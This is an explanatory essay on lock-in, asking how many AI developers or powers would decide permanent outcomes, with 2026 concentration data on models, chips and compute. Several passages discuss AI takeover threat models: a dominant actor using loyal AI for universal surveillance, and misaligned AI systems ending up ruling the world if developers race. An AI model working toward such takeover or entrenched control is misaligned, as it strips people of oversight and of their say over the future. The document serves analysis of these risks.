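# How many AI developers will matter when permanent outcomes can be fixed?

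## What is the question, and why does the number of developers matter?

Some researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) expect that very capable AI systems will one day let whoever controls them fix a set of values, or a form of government, for centuries or far longer. This is usually called lock-in. In 2026 a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lead the development of AI. By the time lock-in becomes possible, if it ever does, there may be only one leading developer, many more than now, or a similar number but different companies. This will affect how many people have a say in a decision that later generations could hardly reverse.

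Suppose the decision is about a constitution that sets the rules a machine army and police force will enforce, and who may change those rules later. If one project controls the only systems fit for the job, its leaders can decide among themselves, and a dispute between them might determine the outcome. Five companies with systems of similar strength would have to bargain, fight, or each write rules for the part of the world they control, and a clause that four of the five detest would probably fail. With hundreds of capable companies, states and movements, it is unclear whether anyone could make the decision at all. Permanent rules would need something like a treaty among most of them, and each signatory would have little influence over the terms.

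### Terms

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI, prefers a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that is based on uncertainty. A feature of the world locks in at a particular time if its long-run fate was open before then and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real chance afterwards. The essay objects to defining lock-in as a state that nobody can leave, because that leaves out some of the central cases, such as a ruler who never dies and could repeal his laws but won't. The collection *what is lock in* takes a plainer definition from Stafforini and Vandermerwe, which counts a property as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The first definition allows a society to go on changing after lock-in, so long as the range of possible outcomes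 has narrowed. The difference hardly matters for counting actors, since on either definition there is a period in which the outcome settles, and the actors who count are those with power during that period. The case for thinking lock-in possible at all rests on AI systems that can enforce a rule indefinitely, because copies of a program need not age or change sides.

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or close to the best capability of the day. A relevant actor is any company, state, coalition or AI system whose decision could by itself change what gets locked in. A frontier developer may not be a relevant actor if its government can seize its models, and a state that has never trained a model may be one because it makes the chips. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), a summary of one chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also separates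 the people who work on an AI project from the people who control it. Grace remarks that even if the atomic bomb could have given the United States control of the world, a small group inside the project would have struggled to take that control for itself.

Bostrom's book also supplied the term decisive strategic advantage (DSA), meaning a lead in technology and other assets large enough to allow complete world domination. An actor with a DSA could settle the outcome alone. The essay *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares such an actor to a country that gets nuclear weapons a year before its rival and must either use that year or give up its advantage. Capability alone is not a DSA. Grace points out that all the copies of one AI program might together outperform the rest of humanity without conferring a DSA, because different parties control different copies and do not act as a unit.

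An outcome is unipolar if one actor holds decisive power at the end, and multipolar if several actors of comparable strength do. Much of the literature uses a related term, "singleton", for the unipolar case. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can ward off every threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The term covers more than world dictatorships. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. A singleton could therefore grow out of one runaway project or out of a hundred independent powers that agreed to unite, so the number of developers can differ from the number of powers at the end. Riedel, cited in *what is lock in*, says that if an AI singleton has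 values that do not change over time, those values are locked in. Several powers might also lock something in together, for example by treaty.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months and a slow one lasts years or longer, though some writers reserve "fast" for minutes to days. The speed affects how many developers matter because it determines how much of the transition the leader goes through alone. If a follower is six months behind, the leader finishes a four-week takeoff before the follower starts, whereas in a ten-year takeoff they overlap for all but the first six months.

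### What the number changes

Each actor's influence shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of actors. If *n* actors carry equal weight, each has 1/*n* of the influence over the outcome, so a lone project has all of it, each of five companies has a fifth, and each of 200 has half a percent. The same division applies to anyone who can sway one of them, such as a board member, a senior engineer or a minister who licenses the company. Suppose an adviser has a one in ten chance of changing her organisation's position on a clause of the constitution. Her expected share of the whole decision is a tenth if the organisation is the only one, a fiftieth if it is one of five, and one two-thousandth if it is one of 200.

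In practice, developers would have unequal shares of the world's AI capability. If one company had 40 percent and four rivals had 15 percent each, there would still be five actors, but the result might depend on whether the four could combine. The decision rule also matters, because if every party must consent, the smallest can block a clause it could never have imposed. The number of developers is therefore a rough guide to influence, useful for comparing one developer with five, or five with 200, but not for much finer comparisons.

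These shares are so valuable because AI may take influence away from everyone else. The researcher Rose Hadshar set out the argument in an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Today, anyone who wants to stage a coup, run Amazon or invade a country needs many people to cooperate, and those people can limit the plan by refusing. AI workers would remove that limit, because their owner could copy them with money and chips alone, and they would do what they were built to do. Hadshar expects most people to lose the bargaining power that their labour gives them. The remaining actors would then divide among themselves influence that billions of people hold now.

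The same process could happen inside an organisation. Hadshar describes how a company might lay off its staff and replace them with AI systems loyal to a few people at the top, leaving far fewer real decision-makers than its size suggests. Five companies could therefore have as few as five real decision-makers between them.

Having more actors may not always be better. Bostrom listed problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve, including arms races and a race to colonise space that uses up the resources being sought. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* grants that any of these powers might attempt a takeover at any time, and that society could get stuck in arrangements that nobody likes and nobody can leave on their own, but it holds that the dangers of a single organisation in control (a "singleton") have been studied too little. Bostrom himself described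 the main one: "All the eggs are in one basket." When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its rivals overtake it, its people emigrate, foreign inventions come in and a happier neighbour serves as a model for reform. A bad singleton would lack these checks because it has no rivals or neighbours. Forethought adds that a sole ruler would never have to hear an opposing moral argument, and that the world would lose the bargains that people with different moral outlooks might have made.

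Both sides of this dispute can accept the division above. Whether or not a small field is desirable, each developer's character and judgement matter more when there are fewer developers.

### How many, and which ones

How many relevant actors there will be when the outcome settles is a separate question from whether the companies that lead in 2026 will be among them, though people often treat the two as one. If there is only one actor, it might be a present leader or a government programme that doesn't exist yet, and a group of five might include all of today's leaders or none.

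Who the actors are can matter a great deal, even when their number stays the same. Forethought gives the example of either the United States or China becoming the sole dominant power after the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The dominant country's regime might change a good deal over time, but the world's long-run prospects could still depend on which country it was.

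Policies can also target how many developers matter and which ones matter separately. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper about a period in which AI speeds up research enormously, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) address the number of developers by recommending that democratic countries share data centres and the parts of the chip supply chain, and that many parties keep access to the best AI. They address which ones matter by seeking to raise the chance that the politicians and chief executives with the most power over superintelligence are responsible, competent and accountable. Publishing research can also affect the two differently. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argues that openness makes a singleton less likely, but could either increase or decrease the influence of the established powers, depending on whether hardware or software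 holds progress back. For instance, if chips are the scarce input, free software is most useful to those who already own them.

To estimate how much today's leaders will matter, we have to multiply the two answers. An example with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose there are five equal leaders, and we want to know what one of them, company A, can expect.

| What happens to the field | Chance that A is still in it | A's share if it is | A's expected share |
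|---|---|---|---|
| The same five remain | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| One remains, equally likely to be any of the five | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| One remains, with an even chance that it is a newcomer | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| The five remain and five equals join them | 100% | 10% | 10% |

A shrinking field doesn't raise company A's expected share if A is no more likely to survive than its rivals. It replaces a guaranteed fifth with a one-in-five chance of everything. If the field shrinks to a single actor that may come from outside, A can even be worse off on average, by as much as if the number of equals had doubled. Likewise, the adviser inside company A gains from concentration only to the extent that she has reason to think her own company will be among the survivors.

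### Three expectations

Some expect AI development to produce a single winner. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He pointed to a long trend towards larger units of organisation, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. A breakthrough in AI could produce a singleton sooner, because an agency with a decisive lead could use its technology to stop others from catching up. Once in place, a singleton might last for ever if surveillance and other security technologies became good enough to prevent internal challenges. He allowed that some inventions, such as cryptography, could make strong central control harder.

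Hadshar expects a lasting oligopoly, in which power is held by a small group of AI companies, firms in the chip supply chain and the governments that house them. She expects a few organisations to grow, in effect, ten or a hundred times larger because they can use millions of tireless AI workers, while the rest stay the same size. She thinks the gaps between developers will be significant even without a runaway process in which AI builds better AI. She leaves open how concentrated power would become. At one end of her range, a handful of people make the political decisions that matter. At the other, a fairly broad set of organisations become the new powers and elections no longer matter much.

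Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting section to Grace's summary, starts from the observation that new technologies usually spread. A small group with a technical lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless the lead is big enough to make up for the group's size. The group also has a reason to sell or lease its technology, which is worth more the more widely people use it. War weakens that motive because a sale may arm the enemy, but even then Christiano expects allies to share technology until at most a handful of competing factions are left. To break this pattern, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity, which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

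## When does lock-in become feasible, and how many actors does it take?

The number of actors matters only if somebody can lock something in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) made the most detailed case that this is possible in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. With AGI, they claim, people could preserve a detailed statement of values without loss and build institutions that pursue those values faithfully. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers backed such an institution, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They say much less about whether anyone would want to do this. They also think it may not be feasible as soon as AGI exists, because the techniques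 that keep an AI system stable may take longer to develop.

### Preserving values and acting on them

Writing preserves what people said but not how they would have judged a new case. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. A digital mind could answer such questions, whether it was an emulation of a human brain or an AI system that had spent a long time talking through hard cases with an institution's founders. Copying errors need not build up, because if engineers store the data several times and take the majority reading, the chance that random damage changes the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. Running the mind reliably takes more resources than storing it, but a computation of *w* steps needs only about *w* log *w* steps with error correction, which is manageable even when *w* is huge. An earthquake or a meteor could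 still destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would spread copies around the world. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate effort could then destroy them all.

The institution must also act on its values, and it could use AGI systems in place of human staff to do so. These systems would have to be aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their makers intended, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Even an aligned system might drift, because it has to keep learning about the world and its goals may not be separate from the rest of its thinking. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. For a difficult decision, the institution could start fresh copies of the original system, brief them in different ways and let them discuss the answer. It could periodically return systems that do routine work to a tested state. As a last resort, it could forbid any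 line of thought that might change its values, even if this ended progress in philosophy.

They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid and those about alignment and drift less certain, because they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth and accepts complete stagnation, which they think could remain stable for millions of years.

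The economist Robin Hanson, who has written at length about digital minds, is more sceptical. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson 2022) points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, but their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots". This is a good reply to anyone who infers fixed values from immortality alone. It is weaker against Finnveden and colleagues, whose case relies on resets and tests that have never been available to firms or cities, which cannot restart their founders and ask them what they meant. But nobody has tried these methods over long periods. Hanson also doubts that an AI's values would sit in a separate module that learning wouldn't change.

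### Who must agree or be overpowered

Outsiders have ended many regimes that were secure at home. The Nazis' "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the Second World War. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without invading it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853, after which the government took them up again.

Finnveden and colleagues describe a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of reliably loyal AI systems, and tries to keep its power. It would need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival of similar strength, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. At the extreme, it could assign one AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting enough chips to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or roughly $88,000 a year for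 each person watched. No government could pay that for everyone, so constant surveillance depends on much cheaper computing and a much richer economy. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to bring both, and they suspect that far less surveillance would be enough. On defence, they worry most about hacking, because some attacks may do more damage in a world with centralised power than in a decentralised one.

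The condition that a large majority of economic and military powers agree might be met by one superpower, or it might take 50 states. The institution also has to be safe from everyone who stays out, and even a country with a small economy can be a serious threat. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of North Korea, which has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. Until someone can reliably block nuclear missiles, a would-be dominant institution probably needs the consent of every nuclear power, including those with little or no AI industry. There may therefore be more actors whose consent is needed than there are frontier developers.

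Dominance might not be necessary. Finnveden and colleagues assumed it because that makes stability easiest to demonstrate. They also describe a world whose values stabilize by default, because there are no major technologies left to invent, leaders no longer die, and people can easily give AI systems any goal without making them less competitive. Such a world could have any number of powers.

### Several moments and several counts

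William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, builds on this work but lists more ways early choices could last. Its central case is a constitution that AGI enforces. The rulers train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give it authority over the police and the army, or build police and military AI that obeys the constitution. They store copies of the AGI in many places and occasionally reload the original version to check whether its successors still hold to their goals. A single country could do this within its borders, and the result would matter for the whole world if that country later became dominant or kept a stable share of power.

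The other mechanisms need different technologies and leave the decision to different actors. MacAskill does not say who would decide in each case, but the last column of the table follows from how each mechanism would work.

| Mechanism | What has to exist first | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-enforced constitution in one country | AGI that keeps its goals, and control of police and army | Whoever governs that country |
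| AGI-enforced treaty | The same, and a way to inspect the other side's AI | The governments that sign |
| Global concentration of power | A lead that others cannot contest | The one or few who hold it |
| Design of new beings | Control over what AI systems prefer; for children, advanced biology | AI developers and their regulators, later also parents |
| Self-modification | Digital people, or a much better understanding of the brain | Each person who fixes their own beliefs, if they also hold power |
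| Space settlement | Industry able to launch fast probes | Whoever can launch, or whoever allocates the territory |

Developers could begin designing new beings almost as soon as AGI arrives, because they already choose what their systems are trained to prefer. MacAskill worries that people might then lock the moral norms of the day into the minds that come after them. Wide space settlement would probably come later. He estimates that sending small probes at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take as much energy as the Sun puts out in minutes or hours. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he puts the Sun's output at a billion times the sunlight that falls on Earth, so one minute of it equals about 1,900 years of Earth's sunlight. Launching on that scale would need an industry that had already spread far beyond Earth,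 although the first few probes would need much less.

Which actors matter, and how many, could change a good deal between these dates. Five companies might shape the preferences of the first AGI systems, two governments might later sign a binding treaty, and a single power might control the industry that launches the probes. MacAskill points out that a country or company that seized unclaimed resources in the solar system could turn a temporary lead into permanent material superiority without military action. The number of actors that matter might then fall to one, even if it was five when AGI arrived.

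How much this matters depends on the pace of change. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, which summarises MacAskill's argument, says that many of the mechanisms would arrive in quick succession if AI sets off explosive technological and industrial growth. MacAskill thinks there is a more than one-in-three chance that AI begins to accelerate its own progress in this way within ten years. If everything arrived within a few years, the same actors might well be present throughout, but there would be little reason to expect that over several decades.

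The decisive moment might also come before any of these technologies is ready. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their power for only ten years. They use those years to secure the next 20, then the next 40, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such stages would take the regime past 10,000 years. But if each stage had a 90 percent chance of success, the regime would have only about a 35 percent chance of getting through all ten, so the leaders would have to make their power more secure at each stage as well as plan further ahead. MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless renewed, perhaps after 20 years. This would work against the process by forcing a new decision while the field might still be changing.

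### Why the date depends on the count

When lock-in becomes possible depends partly on how many actors there are. A dominant institution could use AI systems that are slower, more expensive and less capable than the best available, because it could stop anyone else from using better ones. It could also spend years examining the inner workings of each system before trusting it. A company or state with close rivals might lose its position if it did the same. Finnveden and colleagues make this point to show that lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of the alignment problem, but the problem is that easy only for an actor that doesn't have to keep up with others.

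Suppose that slow, heavily checked AI with stable goals becomes possible five years after AGI, but a version that can compete with unchecked systems takes 15 years. A dominant actor could lock in its values in year five, while five rivals would have to wait until year 15 unless they agreed to use the slower systems together. The date of lock-in would therefore depend partly on the number of actors, and an early lock-in would probably involve either one actor or a group that had stopped competing.

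Futures that contain a lock-in may therefore have fewer actors than futures in general. In another invented example, a lone leader and a crowded field are equally likely, and lock-in follows 60 percent of the time with a lone leader and 20 percent with a crowded field. Three quarters of the futures with a lock-in then have a lone leader, compared with half of all futures. Anyone who cares specifically about influence over lock-in should give concentrated fields more weight than they would get in a forecast of the AI industry alone.

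The size of this effect depends on how much stable goals reduce performance. If aligned systems with fixed goals performed as well as any others, rivals could adopt them without falling behind, and many competing developers could reach lock-in almost as soon as a single leader. If aligned systems performed much worse and nobody slowed down, developers might deploy misaligned systems before anyone had learned to align them. Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI would then probably end up ruling the world, in which case the relevant actors would be AI systems rather than developers.

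### One dominant actor

A dominant actor is free to make choices that a rival could punish an ordinary competitor for making. Assadi considers three conditions that could give people this freedom: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a defensive advantage strong enough to let each territory ignore the rest. Any of these could prevent what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. If none of them exists, he finds it hard to see how anyone could choose the long-term future. The probability that all three are absent is then a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. For example, if each had an even chance of being absent, given the absence of the ones before it, the bound would be one in eight, though Assadi offers no estimate of his own.

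The case for lock-in is best developed for a single dominant power, whether a company, a country or a world government. Finnveden and colleagues show fairly convincingly that such a power could keep rivals down if its AI systems stayed loyal. Hanson's main objection is to how it would arise. He thinks only an extremely sudden jump in one AI system's abilities could produce a takeover of the whole world, and he doubts this will happen. His objection makes a single dominant power less likely, but it doesn't show that one would be unstable once it existed.

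Even a dominant power would find some constitutions hard to keep. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that wants to stay in power, obey its population and not interfere with what people believe. If a new technology led people to want a different government, the institution would have to give up one of these aims. A ruler with simple demands would not face this conflict, so a cruel regime might be easier to fix in place than a liberal one. But a liberal constitution could fix the right to vote and leave the laws open, so that the population could still make changes within a lasting, stable system.

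### An agreement among several

Rivals may fail to reach a bargain that would benefit them all because none can be sure the others will keep their word. Domestic courts solve this problem for businesses by enforcing agreements, but sovereign states have no such court. Finnveden and colleagues think AGI could supply the missing enforcement. The parties could design AI systems whose goals represent a compromise between their interests and give those systems the military means to uphold it. If everyone accepted the same slow, heavily checked systems, nobody would fall behind the others by using them, and several actors could reach lock-in as early as a single actor could.

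Inspection is the difficult part of an AGI-enforced treaty. Each party would need to verify that all of the other's police and military AI was loyal to the agreement, which requires a much better understanding of how AI systems work internally than anyone has now. Secrecy makes verification harder. Assadi notes that the United States might struggle to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without revealing how to destroy them. Cryptographic methods that prove a claim while revealing nothing else might help. Inspection also gets harder with more parties. Unless they all trust a common inspector, each pair must inspect each other, and there is one pair among two parties, ten among five and 19,900 among 200.

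Groups have coordinated without a ruler before. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They did the monitoring themselves. Their success depended on the group being small, the fishing ground being shared and cheating being visible to everyone. An agreement on AI would have to work among states that can hide their data centres. It would also have to cover everyone who could later become a threat, so two leading powers could not lock in much on their own if a third could catch up.

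Hanson worries instead that a central body strong enough to limit competition among nations may come to dominate them. MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe The Future* favours institutions that preserve a variety of values and allow centuries of reflection, but Hanson thinks such institutions could cause the lock-in that MacAskill wants to avoid. The danger seems greatest if a treaty's signatories give its enforcement system broad discretion and no end date. A treaty that only bans certain weapons would lock in much less.

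### Many actors, each secure at home

If defence takes far fewer resources than attack, a weak power can hold its territory against a strong one, and lock-in may require neither a dominant actor nor a treaty. Each power could also develop AI slowly and check it carefully, because falling behind its neighbours would no longer be fatal. Hundreds of actors might then lock in hundreds of different constitutions.

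Past defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, lasted only until someone found a way past them. A permanent balance would require defence to keep its advantage until nothing important was left to invent. MacAskill thinks this is most plausible between star systems, where distance may protect the owner. Whoever held a system at the start could then keep it indefinitely, unless they sold it or gave it away. If each system went to whoever reached it first, the powers strongest when settlement began would own nearly everything, while an auction would favour the richest.

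This structure would fix the distribution of power more firmly than any one set of values, since each owner could still change its mind. It might also make permanent an outcome that nobody had decided on. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of independent groups that send waves of colonists in different directions until the groups can never coordinate again. The structure would fail if anyone could build a weapon that destroyed everything everywhere, because no one could police all the others.

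### Competition as a permanent condition

Without any of these three structures, many powers would go on competing, which would seem to keep the future open. A commenter on MacAskill's summary asked whether natural selection wouldn't decide the outcome if several undying institutions with conflicting values fought one another, leaving the future no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth.

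Competition might prevent lock-in for a long time, but Assadi argues that it can also settle into a stable state. His main example is the rise of farming. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win when growing populations fought over territory, and foragers had to move away, die out or start farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and suffered more disease, and most people would probably not have chosen the change if they had been given the choice. Industry later upset the order that farming had produced. If technology ever stops advancing, there may be no further upheaval of that kind, and whatever practices are most competitive at that point could stay dominant indefinitely. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) had already described futures in which unchecked evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation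 while gradually eliminating forms of life worth caring about. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds lose conscious experience because it doesn't help them compete.

Hanson accepts that competition may make values converge in the long run, but guesses that central regulators would make this happen much faster. Assadi himself observes that many modern practices seem to be competitive handicaps, such as restricting nuclear power more tightly than more dangerous fuels. Selection needs time to remove such practices, and technology now changes conditions too quickly. A competitive equilibrium would therefore probably arrive long after a dominant actor or a group of treaty partners could have locked something in.

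This would still count as lock-in under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, because far fewer outcomes would remain possible afterwards. But no company or state could change the result on its own, so by then the number of relevant actors would be zero, however many powers were competing. Only people who had an earlier chance to stop the competition or change its rules could have influenced the result.

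## How concentrated is frontier AI development in 2026?

The number of frontier developers in 2026 depends on what one counts. Releases of advanced models are as spread out as they would be among about twenty equal companies. But only three companies, all American, have held the record for the most capable model since early 2024. A company can do well on either measure without being close to having the power to fix a permanent outcome.

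### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared), and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

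In the earlier example, one company has 40 percent of the market and four rivals have 15 percent each. The squares of these shares add up to 2,500 (1,600 plus four times 225). Dividing 10,000 by 2,500 gives four, so this market is as concentrated as one with four equal firms, although five companies compete in it. The index divided by 100 is also the average market share of a randomly chosen customer's supplier, which is useful for thinking about influence. Here, that customer has a 40 percent chance of buying from the largest company and a 60 percent chance of buying from one with 15 percent, so the average is 25 percent.

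The index does not reflect which firms hold the shares, so a market whose leader changes every two months can have the same score as one that a single company has led for thirty years. The score also depends heavily on how the market is defined, which matters a great deal for AI.

### From models to minerals

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each layer of the AI industry, from the models down to the refined minerals in the chips. The paper is a single-author preprint, but the underlying data are public. The table gives the main results, with the number of equal-sized firms or countries that would produce each index value.

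| What is counted | HHI | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, by frontier models released in 2025 | about 490 | about 20 firms |
| Use of models on one platform, July 2026 | 1,149 | about 9 firms |
| Cloud services, by revenue in 2025 | 1,410 | about 7 firms |
| Chip-design software | 2,030 | about 5 firms |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 firms |
| Developers' home countries, by models released in 2026 | 5,539 | 1.8 countries |
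| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 firms |
| Gallium production | 9,804 | 1 country |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1 firm |

United States agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800, which is equivalent to about five and a half equal firms. On these figures, model developers and cloud companies are below that threshold, and suppliers of physical inputs are far above it. Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI focuses on the least concentrated part of the industry. The evidence is convincing for the suppliers but much weaker for developers.

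The score of 490 is based on the number of models each developer released, regardless of capability. The 2025 sample contains 164 "frontier" models, and one that set a new record counts the same as one that lagged far behind. A developer can also raise its share by releasing more versions. The score therefore shows that many organisations can train a large, fairly advanced model, but not how many could match the best.

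The nationality index for 2026 is based on only 23 models, released up to July. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would produce exactly 5,539, and moving two models from the first country to the second would lower the index to about 4,930. The 2025 data cover 164 models, of which Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68. That gives an index of at least 4,040, equivalent to about two and a half countries with equal shares. In both years, two countries released most of the models.

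Epoch AI, the research organisation whose database Akimitsu used to count releases, also measures how capable models are. Every model to reach the frontier of its capability index since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. If the concentration index for nationality counted only these record-holding models, it would be 10,000.

The usage figure covers only OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. In July 2026, the largest provider there had 19 percent of usage and no other had as much as 16 percent, while Chinese developers together had about 66 percent. OpenRouter's users are presumably more willing than most to switch between models. OpenAI has around one billion users worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and most of them probably reach its models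 through its own products, so OpenRouter's figures would miss them. Akimitsu acknowledges that the platform provides only a snapshot and can't substitute for a census.

### Who has the best model

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's general capability to its expected result. This allows comparisons between models that took different tests, even after the best models have reached the top of an older one.

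OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. Epoch AI found that these models typically led for about seven weeks, and none led for more than 98 days. All 17 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times. That is correct for models but overstates the turnover among companies, because OpenAI's new models often overtook its own earlier ones. From mid-April to mid-November 2025, the record passed from o3 to o3-pro, then to GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, all OpenAI models. The data-visualisation group Globaia counted 12 changes between companies in Epoch's data from March 2023 to a date after June 2026.

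Some of these leads are also too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. By July, Epoch had revised its estimates, and GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models on its own set of ten benchmarks, had Fable 5 nearly five points ahead of any other company's model in June. The two rankings differ on how large Anthropic's lead was, and on whether it had one, but both have Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places.

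The next table shows each leading developer's best-scoring model in Epoch's July data. Epoch AI estimates that the record score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so readers can roughly convert a gap in points into months.

| Developer | Model | Released in 2026 | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June | 161.0 | under 1 |
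| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 155.1 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April | 154.6 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | May | 153.2 | 7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June | 152.7 | 7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April | 151.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | 149.7 | 10 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | April | 148.9 | 11 |

Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are Chinese, and the other five are American. The French company Mistral is hard to rank because Epoch lists its August 2025 model, Mistral Medium, without a score, and the 118 points for its small Mistral NeMo model date from July 2024.

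The number of competitors depends on how far behind a company can be and still count. Of the nine developers in the table, two are within three months of the record, four within six months, and all nine within a year. If a takeoff lasted a few weeks, only OpenAI and Anthropic would have been close enough in July 2026 to go through it at nearly the same time, but all nine would have been close enough if it lasted several years.

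The order in the middle of the table is uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval for Muse Spark runs from 151 to 162 points, which includes the scores of Google, Alibaba and Z.ai. A company that last released a model in February may also have a better one nearly ready, so the table may make it look further behind than it is.

Globaia now puts the record at 174, almost 13 points higher than in July, which would be eleven months of progress at the earlier rate. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on its index and reported a small gain for Google with Gemini 4 Neon. The months in the table therefore describe the summer of 2026, and the ranking of individual companies is likely to change again before anyone can fix a permanent outcome.

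### Who has the chips

A developer with an excellent model and few chips can run only a few copies of it. Compute, meaning computing capacity, is therefore part of any lead that could become decisive. Epoch measures it in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, the five American developers with the most compute were using these amounts for research, training and serving customers:

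| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

If these five are the whole market, their shares give an HHI of about 2,220, equivalent to four and a half equal firms and above the US threshold for high concentration. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had about 16 million H100 equivalents of working AI compute at the time, and that the five developers together used less than half of it. Much of the rest probably runs weaker language models, social media recommendation systems, and models for images, biology or robotics. Widening the market to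 all 16 million, and treating every other user as tiny, lowers the index to about 325, equivalent to 31 equal users, even though the five developers' compute is the same.

The narrow boundary suits a question about who can build the best AI today. The wider one is useful because the owners of other chips could decide to use them for frontier AI. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but its frontier laboratory probably used less than half of that. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's total. Both could move a great deal of compute to their AI laboratories without buying more chips, and Epoch AI thinks Meta may already have begun to do so.

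OpenAI and Anthropic are in a weaker position than their usage suggests because they own very few of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the largest American owners, although Chinese organisations released nearly half of the year's frontier models.

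Rival developers also rent computing power to one another. Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of its Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second site. Such contracts may have little effect on a company's independence in ordinary times, but in a struggle over permanent power, a data centre's owner could refuse to renew the contract or cut off access, and a developer with excellent models could be unable to run them. Counting five independent developers may therefore overstate the number who could act alone.

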